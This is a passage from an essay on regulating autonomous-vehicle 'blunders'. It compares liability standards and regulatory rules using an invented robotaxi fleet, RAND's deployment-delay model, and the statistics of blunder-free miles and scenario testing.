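After the Cruise crash, the woman's lawyers might have needed experts on how the software told frontal collisions from side collisions, and on a mislabelled map, to prove that the software was defective. Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, they could instead have tried to prove negligence simply by arguing, much as Exponent did, that no reasonable driver would move off after running someone over.

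Holding companies to the duty of a human driver would penalise them for rare blunders, but a company whose cars crashed much less often would still benefit because it would have fewer victims to compensate. A more serious limitation is that this duty doesn't help people who could have been saved only by a machine that reacts faster than a human. After a crash like the one in Santa Monica, the child's family might have to argue that a reasonable driver would have been going more slowly, or rely on product liability.

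Legislators could adopt the proposal by statute, but it isn't the general rule in American law.

### What would ordinary consumers expect?

Existing product liability law in some American states treats a product as defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a normal or foreseeable way. Other states mainly weigh the risks of a design against its benefits, and often require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

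California allows both approaches, but its Supreme Court limited the consumer test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). Jurors may use it only when everyday experience tells them how safely a product should perform. The court's examples included cars that explode while idling at a stoplight. For technical questions, such as how a car's frame should behave in a particular kind of collision, jurors must weigh risks and benefits with help from experts.

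This distinction suits non-humanlike blunders unusually well, because the more obvious a mistake is to an ordinary person, the easier it should be to bring under the consumer test. Jurors don't need an engineer to tell them that a car shouldn't drive off with somebody underneath it, though they probably would need one to decide whether it should have braked a third of a second sooner.

A company might still lose a case over such a blunder if the court weighed risks and benefits instead. The court would then compare the car's design with a safer version of it, not with human drivers. A fleet that had prevented hundreds of injuries could therefore still have a defective design if a cheap extra check would have stopped its cars from dragging people.

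Consumer expectations are an unstable standard, however. Few people have used a robotaxi, and advertisements that promise superhuman safety may lead them to expect too much. If the cars became notorious for driving into roadworks, companies could argue that ordinary consumers now expect it, and the test would protect people less. Road workers never chose to use the product, although California's courts have extended product liability to bystanders since 1969.

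## Should standards limit such failures separately?

A standard can treat non-humanlike blunders in at least four ways. A total-harm rule requires only a positive risk balance, so a blunder counts only if it hurts someone. A blunder ceiling keeps that requirement and also limits blunders per mile, including harmless ones. An avoidable-crash ban forbids any crash that a careful human would have avoided. A situational restriction lets a fleet operate except in situations where its blunders recur. Existing law mixes these approaches, so a hypothetical fleet shows the differences more clearly.

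### Four rules, one fleet

The fleet drives 100 million miles in a year, 80 million on city streets and 20 million on freeways. Human drivers would seriously injure 100 people over the same distance, 90 in the city and 10 on freeways. The fleet seriously injures 20, of whom 17 are in the city and three on freeways.

The fleet also makes 30 blunders. In 25, a car drives into a closed freeway lane, and one of those cars seriously injures a road worker. The other five happen on city streets and have nothing else in common. One of them seriously injures a pedestrian. A careful driver would have avoided these two crashes, but not the ones that injured the other 18 people. The ceiling is one blunder per ten million miles, or ten a year for this fleet.

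The table assumes that the fleet's performance stays the same next year and that human drivers take over any miles it gives up.

| Rule | Verdict | Serious injuries next year | Robotaxi blunders next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm only | Carry on | 20 | 30 |
| Total harm plus a blunder ceiling | Suspend the fleet | 100 | 0 |
| Avoidable-crash ban | Suspend the fleet | 100 | 0 |
| Situational restriction | Keep off freeways | 27 | 5 |

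The ceiling looks terrible here only because the penalty for a breach is suspending the whole fleet. A regulator could instead close freeways to the cars. Their five blunders in 80 million city miles would then be within the ceiling, which allows eight over that distance.

Even the freeway restriction leads to seven more serious injuries, because the cars were safer than people on freeways overall, despite entering closed lanes. A narrower restriction could avoid those extra injuries. Suppose all 25 entries happened on two million miles of freeway with planned night works, where human drivers would also seriously injure one person. Keeping the cars off those miles would leave the injury total at 20 and still prevent the 25 entries, provided the company knew where the works were.

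The verdicts change if the fleet is slightly different. If none of its 30 blunders had hurt anyone, it could keep operating under the avoidable-crash ban. If it had made only one blunder all year but that one had injured someone, the ban would stop it and the ceiling wouldn't. And if the 30 blunders had happened in unrelated situations, there would be no common situation for a situational restriction to cover.

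A fleet could also do more harm than human drivers without committing any blunders. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines cars that all drive like an average 18-year-old. They might crash often without having a specific defect that a recall could fix. A situational restriction would not address this problem either, so standards that limit blunders also have to limit total harm.

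### The case for a separate limit

The most practical reason to count blunders is that they can reveal a flaw before it hurts anyone. In the invented fleet, one closed-lane entry in 25 injures somebody. A regulator who counts entries could spot the pattern after two or three, rather than waiting for the first injury, which would take about 25 entries on average. Waiting becomes more dangerous as the fleet grows, since ten times as many cars with the same flaw would seriously injure about ten road workers a year.

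Crash statistics leave out most of this evidence. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) cites an insurance-industry study in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but points out that such figures don't count blocking emergency crews or passing school buses. In July 2026, NHTSA warned that it had found a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

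Total deaths can also fall while one group becomes worse off. In another of Koopman's thought experiments, every car in America is autonomous and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a marked crosswalk near a school, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. That would be more than the 7,522 pedestrian deaths, across all ages, on American roads in 2022. Parents would have good reason to object, even though 30,000 fewer people were dying each year.

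According to Waymo figures quoted by Slotkin, the company's cars have reduced pedestrian injuries overall by 93%. But so few people work on freeways at night that their risk could double without noticeably changing the total. These workers also can't guard against a car that enters their lane without warning. Tsipursky wants companies to publish a plain-language "safety contract" explaining how their cars behave around road works and emergency crews. This would make the cars' normal behaviour easier to predict, but road crews still wouldn't know about a flaw the company hadn't found.

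A blunder could lead to deaths by provoking a ban on a system that saves lives. In the invented fleet, a three-month suspension would lead to about 20 additional serious injuries, and a ten-year ban to about 800. The suspension would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a ban by more than 2.5 percentage points.

Nobody knows whether it would, and Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging makes that case a poor guide. Vital City, an urban-policy publication, reports that New York's governor withdrew a plan for robotaxi pilots in February 2026 because it was too controversial. The withdrawal shows how easily politics can keep robotaxis off the road, but people oppose them for many reasons, including the loss of driving jobs.

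### Forty horrifying deaths

Koopman imagines road deaths falling from 40,000 to 40, with each of the 40 horrifying. This scenario is a good test of the rules as well as of public opinion. In its most extreme version, people would assume a human driver who caused any of the 40 deaths meant to kill.

The avoidable-crash ban would keep these cars off the road, and 39,960 more people would die every year. That is a decisive objection to making the ban absolute. Changing Lanes' *‘As Good as Ridehail’ Isn’t Good Enough (But It's Close)* raises a milder version of this objection to a zero-crash goal for robotaxis, arguing that the goal risks sacrificing good results in pursuit of perfect ones.

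A blunder ceiling wouldn't necessarily ban the cars. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so a ceiling of one blunder per ten million miles would allow about 330,000 blunders a year, and 40 of those could be fatal. If the 40 deaths had a common cause, regulators could require a repair or restrict the cars in the situations where it arose, and everyone would keep most of the benefit.

The choice is harder when the cars save fewer lives. If deaths fell only from 40,000 to 36,000, and no human driver would have caused any of the 36,000, nearly all the victims would have survived with humans driving. Tens of thousands of people would die so that a slightly larger number could live. Most people would want a stronger justification for that than for a change that saved 4,000 lives without causing new deaths.

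### What would a limit cost?

*Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) cites an early estimate of 36,640 American road deaths in 2025. Defant argues that driverless cars should be judged by whether they are safer than human drivers, not by whether they are perfect. Slotkin goes further, arguing that holding machines to a stricter standard than people causes deaths by slowing the adoption of safer machines.

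Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the American research organisation RAND, built the best-known model of how such a delay would affect road deaths. It estimates deaths with and without autonomous vehicles under different assumptions. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they examined.

| Assumption or result | Early introduction | Late introduction |
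|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first, compared with an average human driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | Little room for any |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saves more lives in this comparison mainly because it starts 20 years sooner. The model also assumes that cars improve faster when they drive more. Other inputs include how much people travel and whether companies can upgrade cars they have already sold (Kalra and Groves, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, 2017).

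In every future the RAND research modeled, introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the long run. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that, compared with waiting for cars to be 75% to 90% safer, early introduction could save thousands more lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30. When RAND published the research, Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND stated that neither the spouse nor Nuro had influenced the research, and the full report was peer reviewed.

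If its assumptions about learning hold, the model is strong evidence against waiting decades for nearly perfect cars. It is much weaker evidence against a limit on blunders, which might keep one fleet off some roads for a few months. Waymo reports that its cars already prevent more than 90% of serious-injury crashes where they operate, so they may have reached the model's "nearly perfect" level on that measure while still driving into closed lanes. Kalra also warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. She thought the best time to introduce the cars was probably between the two extremes.

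Even a short restriction could slow learning, because cars that stay off freeways no longer encounter freeway closures. A company could limit the slowdown by sending cars onto freeways with a trained driver ready to take over, or by setting up closures on a test track. Both are expensive, but they put the burden of fixing the flaw on the company instead of the road crew.

### Would the law be making a mistake about machines?

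Opponents of a ceiling can argue that it bases law on people's tendency to judge machines as if they were human. If people are wrong to infer from one absurd mistake that a machine is bad at everything, so is a regulator who suspends a whole fleet over a few closed-lane entries. This is a strong objection to the suspension in the table, which took safe cars off city streets because of what happened on freeways. Justifying the freeway restriction requires only the belief that cars which keep entering closed lanes will probably do it again, so the objection doesn't apply there.

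Schneier quotes two comparisons with medicine that lead to a similar conclusion. A neurosurgeon compared the evidence for driverless cars to a drug trial that doctors end early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be wrong. An author of *Driving Intelligence*, a book on autonomous vehicles, replied that regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths.

The reply is weak as it stands, because patients die in many trials of good drugs, and deaths count against a drug only if more patients die with it than without it. But drug regulators don't look only at total deaths. They often approve a drug that helps most patients and warn doctors not to give it to people with a particular condition. Allowing a robotaxi to operate but keeping it off freeways is a similar approach.

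Engineers might also reduce conspicuous failures by causing more ordinary ones. Suppose the invented company makes its cars brake hard for anything that looks like a traffic cone. Closed-lane entries fall from 25 to five, which lowers total blunders to ten and meets the ceiling. The road worker is no longer injured, but the sudden braking seriously injures ten other people. The fleet now complies with both parts of the rule, even though total serious injuries have risen from 20 to 29.

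Requiring less harm than human drivers cause doesn't prevent this, because 29 injuries are still far fewer than 100. A regulator could also forbid a fleet from becoming more dangerous, but a rise from 20 to 29 in one year could easily be chance. Looking at the braking directly would help, since a software change that greatly increased hard stops would show up in the cars' data long before it did in the injury figures.

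Supporters of a ceiling can reply that judging a fleet only by its total creates the opposite temptation. Koopman asks whether a company that prevents one passenger's death may then run red lights until it has used up the risk it saved. Koopman would set a minimum for each safety criterion and not let a good score on one make up for failing another. Once a fleet met every minimum, nobody could keep it off the road for being imperfect.

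That structure is sensible, but someone still has to set each minimum, and a very strict one could lead to as many deaths as waiting for perfection. Based on the invented fleet, exceeding the blunder ceiling should probably trigger an investigation and the narrowest restriction the evidence allows. A full suspension would make sense if the company was hiding the blunders, or if they were too scattered to avoid and likely to do harm that outweighs the injuries the fleet prevents.

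### Who counts the blunders?

To count blunders, someone has to decide what a careful driver would have done, usually after learning how the incident ended. Koopman expects a lot of hindsight bias in such judgements. A panel could reduce this bias by watching recordings that stop before the outcome, but even a small error rate would distort the count. If the panel reviewed 1,000 odd but innocent incidents and wrongly called 2% of them blunders, it would add 20 to the count, twice what the ceiling allows the invented fleet in a year.

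Regulators could avoid most of these judgements by listing the forbidden events in advance, such as driving between cones into a closed lane or moving off with someone under the car. Investigators would then only have to establish whether the event happened. But a list can't include blunders that nobody has thought of. Tsipursky would have manufacturers identify the high-risk situations themselves and demonstrate what their cars do in each. Manufacturers know their software best, though they have a reason to leave out situations their cars handle badly. A panel would still have to judge unlisted blunders, but it would have far fewer cases.

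Koopman suggests asking whether the behaviour could cost a human driver their licence, a test that courts and licensing authorities already understand. Koopman acknowledges that this is hard to apply to a fleet, because thousands of cars have in effect the same driver. The invented fleet commits 30 blunders a year, enough to cost a human driver their licence, but only one per 3.3 million miles, a distance an average American would take nearly 250 years to drive. Treating the fleet as one driver makes the test far too strict, while treating each car as a separate driver could let the company avoid any penalty for a shared flaw for years.

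Most blunders hurt nobody, so an accurate count depends on finding the harmless ones. Passengers and police report some of them, but the company has the recordings, and a ceiling on blunders gives it a reason not to examine them closely. Aviation's partial solution, since 1976, has been to let American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, with some protection from penalties. A robotaxi regulator could similarly be lenient when a company promptly reports a blunder, punish it severely for hiding one, and check a random sample of recordings.

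The company could also lower its blunder rate by driving more easy miles. If the hypothetical fleet added 250 million miles on quiet roads without another blunder, it would have 30 blunders in 350 million miles and meet the ceiling, even though its cars had entered just as many closed lanes. Measuring closed-lane entries per closure encountered would prevent this.

### How many clean miles are enough?

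If a fleet commits blunders at random at a rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

A fleet that drives 30 million miles without a blunder has therefore shown that its blunder rate is below one per ten million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock apply an equivalent formula to deaths and calculate that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Those cars would cover 30 million miles in about 16 months, and the hypothetical fleet would do so in less than four months.

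The required distance rises quickly if the fleet makes any blunders during the trial.

| Blunders during the trial | Miles needed to show fewer than one per ten million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million |
| 1 | 47 million |
| 2 | 63 million |
| 3 | 78 million |

A good fleet could easily fail such a trial. A fleet that averages one blunder every 100 million miles, ten times better than the ceiling requires, still has a 26% chance of committing at least one in 30 million miles. Much also depends on who bears the burden of proof. The invented fleet's five blunders in 80 million city miles are below the ceiling, but they are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3 per ten million miles, which is above it. A regulator who required proof of compliance would have to bar the fleet even from the city, while one who required proof of a breach would let it stay there. Its 25 blunders in 20 million freeway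 miles would clearly breach the ceiling under either rule.

The calculation also assumes that blunders are independent and occur at a constant rate. They are probably not independent, because cars that share software also share its flaws. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025) warned that every software update, which might come weekly, and every change in driving conditions could invalidate earlier experience. Peter Ladkin (2025), a specialist in system safety, replied that Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic was still correct. Both are right, because the formula gives the miles needed for one unchanging system, and a system that keeps changing may never drive that far between changes.

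If the count restarted every week, the hypothetical fleet would drive only about 1.9 million miles each time. Even with no blunders, the upper limit on the blunder rate would be about 16 per ten million miles, far above the ceiling. Restarting the count would also penalise companies for improving their software. A company that found a flaw might delay fixing it to keep its count of blunder-free miles, which would leave road crews in danger for longer.

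The count should therefore restart only when an update could affect that behaviour, and even then some of the old evidence remains useful. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes statistical methods that combine new miles with cautious assumptions based on what engineers already know about a system. *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes also considering how rigorously a company engineers its cars, what it learns from them in use and how open it is about safety. These are harder to measure than miles, but they remain relevant after an update.

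### Can scenario tests replace miles?

Engineers can stage closures on a track or in a simulator instead of waiting for cars to come across them. This scenario-based testing can find a rare flaw much faster than ordinary driving, but only if the engineers test the right situations.

Suppose one traffic situation in 10,000 is a lane closure, and a car wrongly enters 1.25% of closures. Engineers who test the car in 1,000 random situations have about a 0.1% chance of discovering the flaw. If they instead divide the 1,000 tests equally among 20 types of situation, including closures, they will test 50 closures and have a 47% chance of discovering it.

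Random driving can also be better than scenario tests at revealing a flaw. If lane changes make up half of all traffic situations and the car gets one in 500 lane changes wrong, 1,000 random situations will include about 500 lane changes and have a 63% chance of revealing the flaw. If only 50 of 1,000 scenario tests involve lane changes, the chance is 10%. Zhao and colleagues show mathematically that neither method is always better.

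They also point out that engineers have no agreed rule for when to stop testing scenarios, and that passing them all doesn't show how often the car will fail on real roads. Estimating that rate requires knowing how common each situation is and how closely the simulator matches reality. Finding more faults also doesn't always make a car much safer. A study of large IBM systems found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each expected to cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one would hardly matter to the owner of a single machine, but in a fleet of 5,000 cars operating around the clock, it would cause a failure about once a year.

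For a known blunder, scenario tests can provide much the same statistical evidence as road driving. If cars meet a closure every 10,000 freeway miles, entering one every ten million miles means entering one in every 1,000 closures. Passing 3,000 realistic and varied closures would therefore be as strong evidence as driving 30 million freeway miles without entering one. In a good simulator, the company could repeat the test after every update. The regulator would have to keep changing the closures so that engineers couldn't tune the software to ones they had already seen.
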